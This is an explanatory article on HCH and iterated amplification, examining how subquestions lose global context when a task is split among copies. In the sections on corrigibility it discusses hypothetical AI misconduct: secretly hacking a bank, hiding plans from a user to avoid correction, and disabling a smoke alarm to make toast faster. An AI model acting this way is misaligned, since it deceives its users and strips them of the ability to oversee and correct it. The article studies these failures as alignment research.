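# Loss of global context in HCH and iterated amplification

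## What are HCH and iterated amplification, and what does each copy see?

HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment from research on AI alignment, which aims to build AI systems that do what their users want. A person answers a hard question with the help of copies of themselves, and each copy can consult further copies. Iterated amplification trains a machine learning model to approximate the answers that such a tree of copies would give. The researcher Paul Christiano proposed both ideas while looking for a way to train AI systems on tasks too big for anyone to demonstrate or check, such as designing a city's transit system. People can still do and check small pieces of such a task. If enough well-done pieces add up to a good answer, then people can guide work that no single person could follow.

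A copy that receives a piece of the task usually sees little else, so it may answer its question well and still be unable to tell whether the question was worth asking. It lacks global context, which is whatever it would need to know about the original question, the purpose behind it and the rest of the tree to judge its own question.

### The definition of HCH

Christiano, writing as paulfchristiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a post that first appeared in January 2016, asks the reader to imagine a person called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. Given a question Q, the machine returns exactly what Hugh would answer if Hugh had the machine. Consulting it therefore amounts to consulting a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on down. As an equation:

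HCH(Q) = Hugh's answer to Q, given access to HCH

HCH appears on both sides of the equation, and readers of the post soon asked how the recursion ends. If Hugh types every question straight into the machine, no copy does any work. Any answer would then satisfy the equation, since each Hugh would relay whatever came back. A commenter, Vaniver, described a habit that works. Hugh answers a question himself when he can. Otherwise he splits it into simpler questions, puts each one to the machine separately and combines the results. For example, if Hugh cannot prove a conjecture but sees that three lemmas would settle it, he sends off the three lemmas, and the copy that gets the first may split it again.

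Christiano conceded that if the chains of questions never end, specifying the human does not uniquely determine HCH, because a whole class of processes fits the definition and anyone relying on HCH has to rule out the bad ones. Another commenter, cousin_it, had suggested a bad one, in which an answer brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer.

Christiano meant the definition to make "a human's enlightened judgment" precise. He offered it as the best specification he knew, though he said it had plenty of problems. *Epistemology of HCH* quotes an earlier post in which he similarly defined his "considered judgment" about a question as what he would say after a few days' work with ordinary tools and an oracle that answers any further question with his considered judgment about it.

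Nobody has perfect copies of Hugh, so the post also defines versions that someone could build. For a prediction algorithm P, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. P predicts one person's response, with its own predictions serving as that person's helpers, so it doesn't have to predict the output of an endless tree directly. Christiano warned against confusing HCHᴾ with P's prediction of HCH, which would generally be more accurate but harder to implement. HCHᴾ cannot be more capable than P, and his hunch was that it would probably be less capable.

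### One round of iterated amplification

Iterated amplification turns the idea into a training loop with two steps. In amplification, a person answers a question with the help of many calls to the current model. In distillation, one fast model learns to reproduce the answers from this slower process. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the simplest version. A human H answers a question with access to a model M, a procedure called Amp(M), and the trainer repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M).

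*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the fullest account of iterated amplification. Each round begins with a question Q. A person, H, asks the model, X, a fixed number of subquestions, getting an answer to each before asking the next, and then writes an answer to Q. A second model, H′, learns from full transcripts of this process to choose subquestions and combine the replies as H does. H′ then takes H's place and, with X's help, produces many more question-answer pairs for X to train on.

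At first X answers at random, so H gets no useful help and X learns only to copy what H can answer alone. Once X can do that, H can answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into parts for X, and X learns to answer those harder questions directly. As this repeats, H with X's help stays slightly more capable than X alone, and X keeps learning to match it. If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H.

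One of the toy tasks in the 2018 paper shows what a single call contains. A fixed rule shuffles 64 items, and the question is where item x ends up after eight shuffles. The decomposition (how the question is split and the answers combined) is to ask where x ends up after four shuffles, call that place y, and then ask where y ends up after four shuffles. The second call contains only the question about y, so whoever answers it can't tell that y is a halfway point, and doesn't need to for this task.

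The method keeps the pieces small because people can supply a training signal only at that scale. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) bases the method on the assumptions that a person can identify the smaller parts of a task and can do very small instances of it. For example, nobody can grade "defend a collection of servers and routers" as a whole, but a person can split it into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and ways the two might interact, and can say whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The method has no external score for a good answer, so the standard depends on how H splits questions and weighs the replies. H therefore has to be able to do both competently at every step.

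Small steps also take less supervision to learn. Christiano and colleagues needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the decomposer on each of their five toy tasks, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct examples. Training took only modestly more steps, with about twice the computation per question. But the decomposer was a hand-coded algorithm, and they say the experiments provide no evidence on whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

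In the 2018 paper, "context" means the body of facts that a question is about, such as a hundred-page design document. The model X takes in all of it, while H looks at small parts as needed. The reason for asking is separate from this context, so X could process every page of the document without receiving any information about why someone wanted the third paragraph checked.

Training discards the decomposition tree, and the finished model, X, may learn to treat a problem as a whole. But X learns from the answers of a team that worked in pieces, so it also learns to imitate the mistakes the team makes because it lacks context.

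### A node's workspace

Ought, a nonprofit, set out to test with real people whether hard thinking can be split into small, separate tasks, an approach it called factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* starts from a person with 15 minutes and a computer, who may delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies with 15 minutes each. If each of those copies also has 100 assistants, the tree contains 10,101 people. Together they do about 2,500 hours of work, but none of them works for more than 15 minutes.

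Each copy, together with the question it has received, is a node. The node that asked is its parent, the nodes it asks are its children, and the node at the top holds the root question, the one the user wants answered. In Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a node works in a small workspace with a question, a body that fills up with subquestions and their answers, and a reply. Ought's example is "What is 351 * 5019?", with 300 times 5019 as one subquestion. Carried to the end, the work could go like this:

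| Node | Question | Body | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | What is 351 × 5019? | 300 × 5019 is 1,505,700; 51 × 5019 is 255,969 | 1,761,669 |
| First child of the top | What is 300 × 5019? | 3 × 5019 is 15,057 | 1,505,700 |
| Child of the first child | What is 3 × 5019? | empty | 15,057 |
| Second child of the top | What is 51 × 5019? | 50 × 5019 is 250,950 | 255,969 |
| Child of the second child | What is 50 × 5019? | empty | 250,950 |

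The person at each node sees only that node's row. Someone who gets "What is 3 × 5019?" answers 15,057 without ever seeing the number 351. This works for arithmetic because 3 × 5019 is the same whatever the answer is used for.

With real people, more than one person may work on a single node. If one person handled the whole node, they would have to wait for answers to their subquestions, which would give them extra time to think and break the 15-minute limit. Ought preferred to have one worker handle the workspace up to the first subquestion and a different worker continue when the answer arrives. Anything the first worker understood but did not write down is then lost, so context can disappear within a node as well as between nodes.

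The tree also needs a size limit, so every workspace has a budget of calls to a human worker. A node that asks a subquestion sets how much of its budget the child may use. Suppose the top node has ten calls and allows its first child up to six. The child uses one call for itself and one for its own subquestion, then reports that it used two, which leaves the top node with eight. Ought writes the system as f(x, n), where x is the task and n is the maximum number of calls. HCH is the limiting case with no bound on n. When the budget is finite, gathering background uses up calls, and a child with only enough budget for its own call cannot ask a subquestion to learn more about its task.

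Some material is too long to put into a question, so Ought uses pointers, which are references that a node can open or pass on unread. Recursion and pointers together are enough, in principle, to run any computer program. For example, a book can be stored as a chain of passages. A node asked to "Summarise #1" opens #1 and sees the first few sentences and a pointer, #2, to the rest. It can summarise those sentences, send "Summarise #2" to a child, and merge the two summaries when the child replies. But the child starts partway into the book. Unless its parent said who the characters are or included a pointer back to #1, the child has to work without that information.

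### Weak and strong HCH

In the 2016 definition, a node receives one question and returns one answer. *Epistemology of HCH* notes that this version is now called weak HCH, because Christiano later extended it. In the extended version, strong HCH, two nodes can exchange several messages, including follow-up questions, and the messages can contain pointers to data or to other nodes.

Writers have used "HCH" alone for both the weak and strong versions, which has caused a fair amount of confusion. Christiano came to use it for the strong version, while many of his readers still took it to mean the weak one, and *Epistemology of HCH* uses it for either. The difference can matter when interpreting a claim. In the comments on the original post, cousin_it asked for the hardest problem that could be solved by a tree with ten levels, where each person had one day and ten queries, or roughly 1.1 billion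 person-days in total. paulfchristiano guessed that the tree might get from no calculus to general relativity, provided the nodes could use pointers, and added that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it was also less optimistic, and replied that a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus. Without the proviso about pointers, paulfchristiano's guess would be a claim about weak HCH, which he did not make.

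### Who developed the ideas, and where they stand

Christiano finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and then did alignment research at OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team. By December 2021, when Filan (2021) interviewed him, he was at the Alignment Research Center. Ought published its taxonomy in March 2018 and then built two prototypes: Mosaic, a web app for trees of questions with pointers, and Patchwork, a command-line tool meant as a sounder foundation for several users. In an update some months later, Ought reported only informal trials in which one user did everything. These trials could not measure the loss of context, because the person who answered each subquestion had also written it. Ought knew this and planned trials with about five people to find out how much harder decomposition becomes when the participants are truly isolated.

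Larger experiments followed. The latest items Ought lists, from September 2022, are a software library and a tutorial for writing programs that combine calls to language models. By then, models were doing work that people had done in the early prototypes. Iterated amplification had progressed less as a training scheme. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) includes the 2018 paper among work that addressed the central problem of supervising superhuman models but was mostly limited to theory and toy problems.

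Its standing in 2025 and 2026 is harder to establish. A resource list that stops in 2022 shows only when one organisation published, so it is poor evidence about whether others still use decomposition, perhaps under another name. Alignment researchers have continued to argue about iterated amplification since the 2023 paper. Some use it as a simple illustration of how one generation of AI systems might pass its good behaviour on to the next, without expecting anyone to do it in exactly that way.

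### A question without its reasons

Ought describes the people in its trees as agents "who don't know the big picture", and it openly acknowledged the worry this raises. The answer at the top can be wrong without anyone being in a position to notice, even if every copy acts sensibly on what it sees and no single step looks like a mistake.

The same thing happens outside trees of copies. Suppose someone is choosing a hotel for a trip with a grandmother who cannot climb stairs. They ask a friend for the shortest walk from the station to one of the hotels. The friend checks the map and correctly replies that it takes six minutes by the footbridge. The friend knows that the footbridge has forty steps but not that the grandmother cannot climb them, and the person who asked does not know about the steps. Neither was careless, but the family arrives to find a staircase in the way.

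Between friends this usually comes out in time, because one of them asks what the trip is for or mentions the steps. A node in weak HCH gets only one question and sends only one reply. As a copy of the same person, it shares its parent's general knowledge and habits, but it doesn't know what the parent learned from the root question or from other branches of the tree. The parent could have mentioned the grandmother in the question, but only if it had guessed beforehand that stairs might matter to a question about walking distance.

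## What is lost when a question is split?

A parent writing a subquestion can leave out facts it has, its reason for asking, or limits it takes for granted. These omissions often occur together. The parent can supply a missing fact more easily than a missing purpose, and it may never think of the limits.

### Facts, purposes and limits

In the simplest trees, a copy knows only what is stated in the message it receives. Ought notes that such a tree can't sort a list of a million elements, because the list would not fit into the first copy's question. Pointers fix this, provided the parent realises that the child will need the list.

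The purpose of a question is harder to attach to it. Ought intends every copy to return whatever is most helpful to the copy that asked, but a child who sees only the question has to guess what that would be, and the wording may not help. *Questioning to resolve decision problems* (van Rooy, 2003) gives an example from earlier linguists. As Jill steps off a plane in Helsinki, a flight attendant asks her, "Do you know where you are?" "Helsinki" is a good answer. If a taxi driver asks her the same question as she gets out of a cab in Helsinki, the same answer suggests that she is lost.

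People ask questions, van Rooy argues, because the answers help them make a decision. He describes a decision by the asker's beliefs, the value the asker puts on each outcome, and the actions the asker can choose from. These correspond roughly to the facts, the purpose and the limits that a parent may leave out. One of his decision problems has three equally likely states of the world and these payoffs:

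| State | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| v | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| w | 1 | 4 | 4 |

With no further information, the asker should take action 2, which has an average payoff of 3. Suppose a child has time for only one check, either whether the state is u or whether it is w. If the child knows the question but not the payoffs, the two checks look equally informative, since each singles out one of three equally likely states. But checking for u raises the average payoff to 5, because the asker can switch to action 1 if the state is u and otherwise keep action 2, which then averages 5.5. Checking for w leaves the average at 3, because no other action does better than action 2 whatever the child finds.

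In real conversations, too, the best answer to a question depends on why it was asked. Potts (2012), in *Goal-driven Answers in the Cards Dialogue Corpus*, studied 1,266 transcripts of an online game in which two players search a maze for playing cards without seeing each other's position. The transcripts contain 849 answers to the question "Where are you?", which was sometimes only implied. The answers range from "bottom left" to a count of squares from the nearest wall. Players tended to give rough answers when they were dividing up the maze, and precise ones when they needed to meet or find a particular card. This is only one kind of question in one small game, and the players had the advantage of knowing what stage the game had reached, so nobody had to explain why the question mattered. A node that received only the words "Where are you?" would have to guess how much detail to give.

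A parent leaves some limits unstated because it would not think of crossing them. Wei Dai's post *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) and the comments below it discuss a related worry, that breaking tasks into small pieces could remove what a person knows about being helpful. Wei Dai imagines asking an AI system to make some money and finding that it has secretly hacked into a bank because it did not know the user would think this wrong. A child in HCH would share its parent's general scruples about bank robbery, but it would not know an unstated limit specific to this user or task, such as a promise the user had made to a business partner.

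Christiano replied that he would count the bank robbery as a failure of competence that a capable system could probably avoid. He considered it more serious for a system to hide the hack because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. Such a system would not be corrigible, since a corrigible system tries to help the user and keeps the user informed and able to correct it. A system that avoids correction may keep making a mistake that the user could otherwise have fixed. Christiano's best-known example of a bad split is meant to show that a tree can fail in this more serious way without any node intending it.

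Parents sometimes have good reason to leave context out of a subquestion, because a child who doesn't know which answer its parent is hoping for can't lean towards it. The 2023 paper *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* compared several ways of having a language model reason before it answers. In one of them, called factored decomposition, the model answered each subquestion in a new context. This made it less likely to rely on misleading material in the original question without saying so.

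### Christiano's example about a user's values

Christiano used an example to show how a tree could produce incorrigible behaviour by accident after splitting a question into two sensible-looking ones. A node has to work out what action the user wants it to take. It asks one child, "What are the user's values?", and receives a description. It then asks another child, "What behavior is best according to those values?", and does what that child recommends.

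The child who receives the second question sees V but isn't told that V is a guess about a person, or that the person is available to ask. The child therefore treats V as the goal.

For example, suppose an assistant is planning the user's birthday and thinks there is a 60% chance the user wants a quiet dinner and a 40% chance they want a party. The right choice scores 10 points, the wrong one scores 0, and asking the user first subtracts 1. If the assistant books the dinner without asking, its expected score is 6. If it asks first, it gets 10 − 1 = 9. But the child might see only "Values: quiet dinner 0.6, party 0.4", which reads like a description of someone who enjoys both and slightly prefers dinners. If the child reads it that way, it sees no reason to ask and recommends booking the dinner.

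In the discussion of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano said that the question must represent both the uncertainty in V and the fact that V is supposed to be the user's values. Otherwise the child can't tell what would count as useful information about those values. If it knows that the numbers are a guess about what a person wants, it can see that a short conversation with that person would resolve the uncertainty.

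William, another participant in the discussion, described a worse failure than missing a chance to ask. Suppose V is slightly wrong and the system can tell that the user would intervene if they learned what it was pursuing. The best plan according to V may then include keeping the user from finding out, because V would rate the user's correction as making things worse. William asked whether the split would be acceptable if both children used equally good models of the user, or if the second child optimised only mildly. Christiano answered that the second question was simply a bad one to ask, and that it is "never going to be robustly corrigible" even with a very good model and very mild optimisation.

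He suggested that the node instead ask, "Given that my best guess about the user's values are {V}, what should ..." This wording makes it clear that V is a guess about the user's values, and the answer can be to check with the user or to wait. The correct answer to the old question was the behaviour that scores highest on V, and a child node could find it without considering whether the user would want to be consulted.

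Whether the original split was a mistake also depends on what the parent wanted the answers for. Christiano later said he had been sloppy, and that the two questions are a fine way to find out which action the user would most likely judge best, but a bad way to decide what to do. Neither child can tell which of these purposes the parent has.

Rewording one question does not make the questions below it safe. If a node decides to make breakfast, it might ask a child, "What is the fastest way to make the user some toast?" Christiano warned against asking this because the fastest method might involve turning the grill up full and disconnecting the smoke alarm. He offered two alternatives. One is to ask for the fastest way to "corrigibly" make the toast, which leaves the child to rule out methods that would keep the user uninformed or unable to intervene. The other is to ask for the fastest way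 along with its pros and cons, which the child would work out while devising the method. The child would then report that the method involves disconnecting the alarm, and the parent could reject it.

Asking for pros and cons leaves the decision to the parent, which knows more about the situation, but the child still has to know which effects are worth reporting. If the child hasn't been told that a baby is asleep in the next room, it has no reason to list a noisy toaster as a drawback. Both rewordings restore a general limit that the parent had taken for granted, but not facts that only the parent has.

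Christiano was not sure that a tree could preserve the wish to be corrigible throughout its reasoning, though he thought it looked doable. He expected that doing so would probably require a larger tree for the same performance. He hoped the trained model would avoid this overhead, apart from the presumably small overhead of being corrigible at all. He remarked that "a giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned," and did not claim that when such a tree goes wrong, everyone in it is at fault.

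The example also confused people who had read it closely. Wei Dai had assumed that a description of the user's values would include uncertainty about them, and that the second question would take this uncertainty into account, because leaving it out seemed too obvious a mistake. So Wei Dai thought Christiano was making a different point, about the need to put the user's control first. William had looked for the fault in a mismatch between the two models of the user. Wei Dai guessed that more than 80% of readers were probably confused too, and said that one more sentence, on what the node should do instead, would have prevented it.

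Christiano agreed that the passage was confusing, but he didn't think he could have written that sentence well, because he didn't know exactly what a person in the tree should do to be corrigible. He suspected that readers had misunderstood his new wording too. Two confused readers and a guessed percentage are weak evidence about how often people misread a question. Still, these readers had the whole post and knew Christiano's other work, and they needed several exchanges with him to clear up what a few words meant, whereas a node in weak HCH would have had only those words.

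### A ceiling on the success rate

The values example is part of a more general pattern. The following argument about it is the present author's and does not appear in Christiano and Wei Dai's discussion.

In weak HCH, a node receives only a text. Suppose that the human always takes the same next step when given the same text and the same replies. A node without children then gives an answer that depends only on its text. A node with children writes its first subquestion based on its text alone, so the reply to that subquestion also depends only on the text. The text and the first reply determine the second subquestion, and so on. The text a node receives therefore determines its final answer, however many copies work below it.

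Ought suggests using this property to avoid repeating work, by saving each human response and reusing it whenever the same input comes up again. Reuse is harmless if the response is as good in the new place as in the old one. If the two parents wanted different things, one of them gets an answer meant for the other, but this would also happen without reuse, because the human would write the same answer again.

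Now suppose that the same text can arise in two contexts. Context A occurs with probability p and context B with probability 1 − p, and no answer suits both. Whatever the node replies, it succeeds in A alone, in B alone or in neither. Therefore:

success rate ≤ max(p, 1 − p)

Suppose that 70% of the parents who send the question "How many of these tablets should someone take for a headache?" are asking about an adult, who should take two (so p = 0.7), and 30% are asking about a child, who should take half a tablet. A node that always replies "two" is right 70% of the time, and one that always replies "half" is right 30% of the time. Choosing at random doesn't help. For example, a node that randomly replies "two" in 70% of cases and "half" in the rest is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Always replying "two" is the best strategy, although it gives the wrong answer for every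 child.

A larger tree can read the label, look up clinical trials and check the arithmetic a thousand times. This protects against mistakes about the tablets, but nobody in the tree learns who has the headache. When the top-level answer depends on several such questions, the losses can multiply. If five of them must all be right, and their contexts vary independently with p = 0.7 each, the chance of that is at most 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

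The same ceiling would apply to a far more intelligent node with the same text, and to the trained model in iterated amplification if it got the same input, because the argument does not depend on the human being slow or having only 15 minutes. If the model also received background facts that included the patient's age, as the model in the 2018 experiments received the facts behind each question, it would get different inputs for the adult and the child, and the ceiling would no longer apply.

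The ceiling also applies only if the two texts are identical, including any work budget that comes with the question. If the parent adds "who is six years old", the ceiling no longer applies. The argument therefore shows only that making the tree larger below a question can't make up for what the question left out, not that trees must fail at tasks that need context.

In Christiano's example, the parent wants to predict which action the user would judge to be best in one context, and is about to act in the other. It could ask the child "What behavior is best according to those values?" in both contexts, with the same V. The parent that wants a prediction needs the name of an action, but the parent that is about to act may need to be told to ask the user first. If the child always names an action, more copies below it will help it find a better action by the standard of V, but they won't help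 the parent that should have asked.

### Conditional answers

A node may be able to avoid the ceiling by giving an answer that covers both contexts. It can answer the question about tablets with "Two if you mean an adult, half a tablet if you mean a child." The parent knows who is ill and picks the right part. The success rate then rises from 70% to 100%, and the parent needn't have foreseen that age would matter.

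This works well for one ambiguity, but the number of cases can grow quickly. The right dose may also depend on whether the patient has taken another medicine that day and whether the tablets are the extra-strong kind. Three independent yes-or-no questions give eight combinations, and each may need its own answer. In general, k such ambiguities need up to 2ᵏ cases, or 1,024 for ten ambiguities and more than a million for twenty. A person with 15 minutes could not write out that many answers, and the parent could not read them.

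Covering only the most likely cases helps less as the number of ambiguities grows. With three ambiguities, each split 70 to 30 between two readings, the four most likely combinations cover 78% of cases. With ten, the most likely combination covers less than 3% of cases, and the eleven most likely together cover only about 15%.

Often the node doesn't need a separate answer for every combination. If each ambiguity affects a different part of the answer, the node can deal with them one at a time, and ten ambiguities need twenty short clauses. A rule such as "ten milligrams per kilogram of body weight" can be even shorter, covering patients of every size in one line, provided the dose follows the rule. The node needs all 2ᵏ cases only when the ambiguities interact so that no shorter description fits.

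To give a conditional answer, the node must also notice that the question is ambiguous. Someone who pictures an adult with a headache will write "two" without considering children, and will think the reply is complete. In Christiano's example, the child node could have written, "If V is a guess about someone you can ask, ask them first," but only if it had realized that V might be a guess. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* makes the similar point that a person with a shallow understanding of language often can't tell that a sentence has a second meaning.

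## Can a copy tell that it has been given the wrong question?

A node can check its own work and still miss a fault elsewhere in the tree. Ought describes a tree that fails this way as breaking down "for non-local reasons".

### Steps that look right on their own

In the multiplication tree, a reply of 15,067 to "What is 3 × 5019?" would be a local mistake, because anyone could find it from that row alone. A non-local failure shows up only when someone compares several rows.

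Suppose the root question is how to plan a village fête. One child plans the lunch. It sees from the village hall's calendar that the hall is free at noon, and replies, "Lunch at noon for 200 people, cost £900." Another child plans a puppet show, checks the same calendar, and replies, "Puppet show at noon, cost £150." The top node thinks visitors can choose between the two events and approves the plan, at a total of £1,050, but both events are in the same hall at the same time. The calendar was accurate and both replies were true. The second child should have been asked where to hold a puppet show while lunch takes up the hall, but it could not have learned this from what it was given.

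Local mistakes can spread too. Ought notes that an error by the person at the top makes the whole answer wrong, and so does an error further down if the people who use the reply aren't careful. A person can reduce their responsibility by doing a tiny piece of work and passing on the rest, but they still have to choose the piece well and say how far others can rely on the result. The risk also grows with the number of copies: if each person in a tree of 10,101 has a one in 10,000 chance of making a bad step, the chance of at least one bad step is about 64%. Ought therefore wants trees to become more reliable as they become more capable. Repeating the work is a good way to catch slips in arithmetic, but it wouldn't help with the fête, because a second puppet planner would read the same calendar and choose the same hall.

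Ought has considered keeping workspaces open after a node replies, so that later workers can improve them. The system marks the child's work as out of date when someone rewrites a question, and the parent's work when someone changes a reply. This would let the tree recover once somebody noticed the clash over the hall. But a later worker on the puppet show sees the same row as the first worker did, so someone elsewhere has to discover the clash.

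Ought also suggests turning the entire tree of workspaces into data that nodes can examine, which it calls reflection. A node could ask, "Do any two events use the same room at the same time?" Its children could sort the bookings by room and time and compare neighbours, each reading only a few rows. They would find the clash, but unless someone had also thought to ask about noise, they would not find that the brass band outside will drown out the puppets.

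Ought doubts that reflection avoids the original problem. No copy in the tree can read more than a small part of the data, so reasoning about a large computation is probably hard for the same reasons as solving any complex problem in small pieces. A tree that could reason well about large computations could repair its own decompositions, but it may need those repairs before it can reason that well. The fête example suggests that this doubt applies more to some failures than to others. Copies can search for a kind of failure that somebody has named, and they need global context mainly to work out which kinds to name.

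### Ambiguity that a reader cannot see

Sometimes the fault is in the wording of the question, which the copy can see, but a copy that misses a second meaning may still not notice the fault. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai expects such a copy to take requests too literally and to misread some of them without realising it.

For example, a parent asks what biweekly cleaning would cost per year at £40 a visit. Someone who knows "biweekly" only as "every two weeks" multiplies by 26 and replies £1,040, while someone who knows it only as "twice a week" multiplies by 104 and replies £4,160. Both do the arithmetic correctly and have no reason to doubt their answer. Only someone who knows both meanings can see the need to ask which one the parent meant, so noticing the ambiguity takes more knowledge than answering the question.

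Wei Dai was writing about a version of amplification in which each node reads very little and so can't use much of what a person knows about language. In ordinary HCH, a node is a person who reads whole questions and probably knows both meanings of "biweekly", so the argument is weaker there. It still has some force when the ambiguity comes from the situation, as with the question about headache tablets, which contains no odd word to make a fluent reader stop.

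A node doesn't have to notice every ambiguity to do much better. Let d be the probability that it notices one and answers for both readings. Otherwise it goes with the likelier reading, which is right with probability p. Then:

success rate = d + (1 − d)p

For the tablets, p was 0.7, so a node that notices the ambiguity half the time succeeds 85% of the time, and one that notices it 90% of the time succeeds 97% of the time. If an answer depends on five independent questions like this, the chance of getting all five right is 17% if nodes never notice the ambiguity, 44% if they notice it half the time, and 86% if they notice it 90% of the time.

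In the comments on Wei Dai's post, William suggested training people to notice ambiguities. The proposal depends on whether a community of AI researchers, with a long time to think, could train a person to find an ambiguity in 15 minutes with the help of assistants, not on whether an untrained person would find it in that time. William thought such training looked hard and might fail, and wanted to see what experiments like Ought's would show.

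Wei Dai replied that this seemed as hard as writing a program to model people and detect every error in its model. He argued that if the nodes can't use their ordinary intuitions about language and people, then training them amounts to having them carry out a hand-written algorithm as "human transistors", and he asked why one wouldn't just run the algorithm on a computer. Christiano answered that the algorithm might be far too slow to run directly, and that amplification could turn it into something fast enough to compete with other AI systems. He also thought that people reading small inputs could still express much more than hand-written code.

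But he agreed that a "small core of reasoning", the modest set of abilities from which such a scheme would start, could not reliably detect ambiguities. He wasn't optimistic about finding a core that was good at this from the beginning, but he hoped for one that would get better at it through amplification without starting to pursue goals that conflict with the user's control.

A node that suspects nothing has no reason to consult extra copies, but they could still help if every node had a fixed habit of asking a child, before starting work, "What could this question mean?" A child with a dictionary would return both senses of "biweekly". The habit adds at least one call per question, and nodes must skip it for the checking questions, or they would never get to the work. It is less useful in the tablets example, because the child could list age, weight, pregnancy, other medicines and more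 without reaching a natural end, and it wouldn't know which of these the parent had already settled.

Wei Dai and Christiano also discussed whether such a system could recognise problems it can't handle. Christiano said that it would be free to admit ignorance or hand a problem to some other process. Wei Dai objected that it would first have to realise that it should, and that a person who has improvised a method without any theory behind it may not know where the method stops working. Christiano accepted that recognising one's own errors may be a hard problem, but he saw no reason to predict a simple, systematic error such as overconfidence. There is some reason to predict overconfidence when a person doesn't notice an ambiguity, because someone who knows only one meaning of "biweekly" will usually be surer of the answer than someone who knows both.

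### Delegating the judgement

A person may need knowledge they lack in order to notice that they lack it, and unseen ambiguity is a special case of this problem. In an online debate about HCH, a critic argued that no amount of delegation solves it. The defender had suggested that HCH could devote more than 99% of its effort to checks, with many teams trying different approaches and criticising one another, much as scientists do. If it could, the failures of large organisations might show only that HCH would be wasteful, which matters little in a thought experiment with unlimited copies.

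The critic replied that the problem limits what HCH can do at all. Someone who can't tell real experts in a field from prestigious fakes probably can't identify a person who can. Suppose a node must decide which of two statisticians to trust about a medical trial. It can ask a child to choose, but the child is a copy of the same person and starts out knowing no more statistics. The node then has to judge the child's verdict, and if it asks another child to do that, it has the same problem with the second child's answer.

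A common objection is that people successfully delegate work all the time, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Someone who can't solve a sudoku can still check a finished grid. The critic has replied, in another discussion, that in many ordinary cases the person who delegates could have done the work themselves, but that doesn't cover the sudoku. A node that can easily test an answer doesn't need anyone else's judgement about whom to trust. Without such a test, the node might have its copies study the field, but the outcome then depends on whether they can learn statistics in small pieces. The critic's argument therefore applies to any node, at any level of the tree, that has to weigh answers it cannot test.

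The critic had also noticed that whenever someone raised a problem with HCH, its defenders replied that the people in the tree could do something about it, such as getting a second opinion. Enough of these replies add up to a long, unwritten list of things that the people have to remember to do. The critic wanted to see the whole list in advance, because people don't reliably think of all the right questions on the spot.

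The defender agreed that there was such a list and said that this was the reason for putting a person in the system, since anyone who could write out all the requirements probably wouldn't need the person. The defender imagined a hand-picked team in the role of H, with good tools and a lot of data. Given a couple of weeks and access to HCH, the defender was fairly confident that this team would find remedies at least as good as the ones people had already proposed. The defender didn't think anyone could honestly claim more certainty than that about a system that relies on human judgement.

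The critic had already considered having the team ask HCH which questions the team should be asking, and saw no reason to expect the answer to include every crucial one. To answer, the copies would have to work out which questions to ask, perhaps by consulting further copies, but eventually some copy would have to write down a list without consulting others.

According to the critic, running the system and watching it wouldn't settle the matter either. An observer who doesn't know the right questions can't tell, even from a very long log, that HCH is failing to ask them. The critic concluded that if the team couldn't work out beforehand how to avoid such gaps, it shouldn't expect to do so with HCH's help.

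This conclusion is too strong, because people can often recognise a good question that they would never have thought of. The family in the hotel example didn't think about steps, but if someone had asked, "Can everyone in your party climb stairs?", they would have seen at once that it mattered. A tree can generate many such questions, and a person who knows the purpose can pick out the important ones, but can't recognise in the same way that the list is complete. Developers could also test the tree on problems where they already know which questions matter, but they would still have to guess how well it does on others.

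The critic acknowledged that the same argument applies to anyone's private thinking, since a person working alone can't list the questions that haven't occurred to them. So a fair test of HCH is whether it misses more than people would if they worked on the problem in the normal way for a long time. The critic thought that a faithful simulation of those people would perform about as well as they would. Each departure from that simulation might leave more questions that no part of the system considers, and watching the altered system would generally not reveal whether this had happened.

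The defender wasn't sure that HCH could solve every problem, but saw no strong reason to expect a wrong or harmful answer rather than an admission of its limits and some advice on how to proceed. That expectation is reasonable when the people in the tree can tell that they are stuck. The planners of the fête could not tell, and they would have handed in their plan without reservations.

### Mistakes in the root question

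Every node below the top of the tree has a parent who knows more about why its question was asked. If a child doubts the question, someone in the tree may be able to settle the doubt, and strong HCH gives the child ways to reach them. The top node has only the user above it. The critic argued that if the person at the top fails to get across what they want, nothing further down can correct the error, because no one else knows what they wanted. For example, if the family types "Which hotel is nearest the station?", the tree can measure every route correctly and still send them up the forty steps, because they didn't mention steps.

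The top node could pass a complex question unchanged to something like a scientific community. The defender wouldn't have it split the question straight away, because everything would then depend on one person's first decision. Many teams would try different approaches, while others condensed and criticised their work or judged which approaches looked promising. At every step, nodes would ask about possible misunderstandings, with pointers back to their parents for context, and the teams would duplicate some of the work as a safeguard.

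The critic answered that a question in English is already only a stand-in for what the person has in mind, so forwarding it unaltered preserves any flaws in the wording. The critic had met this problem in conceptual research, where someone trying to define a word such as "knowledge" or "abstraction" can easily end up with a neat definition that fits the word but misses the idea that prompted the search. In the critic's experience, people go wrong more often because they can't clearly express what they want, and rarely because they disagree about what a word like "tree" means.

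Duplicating the work helps only to the extent that the teams make different mistakes. Suppose a single team misreads the root question 20% of the time. If five teams misread it independently and the top node goes with the majority, the error rate falls to about 6%. But the teams consist of copies of one person reading the same words, so they may make the same mistakes. Suppose instead that the wording misleads every team 15% of the time, and that otherwise each team has an independent 6% chance of misreading it. A single team still misreads the question about 20% of the time, but a majority of five now misreads it about 15.2% of the time, and adding more teams can't bring the rate below 15%.

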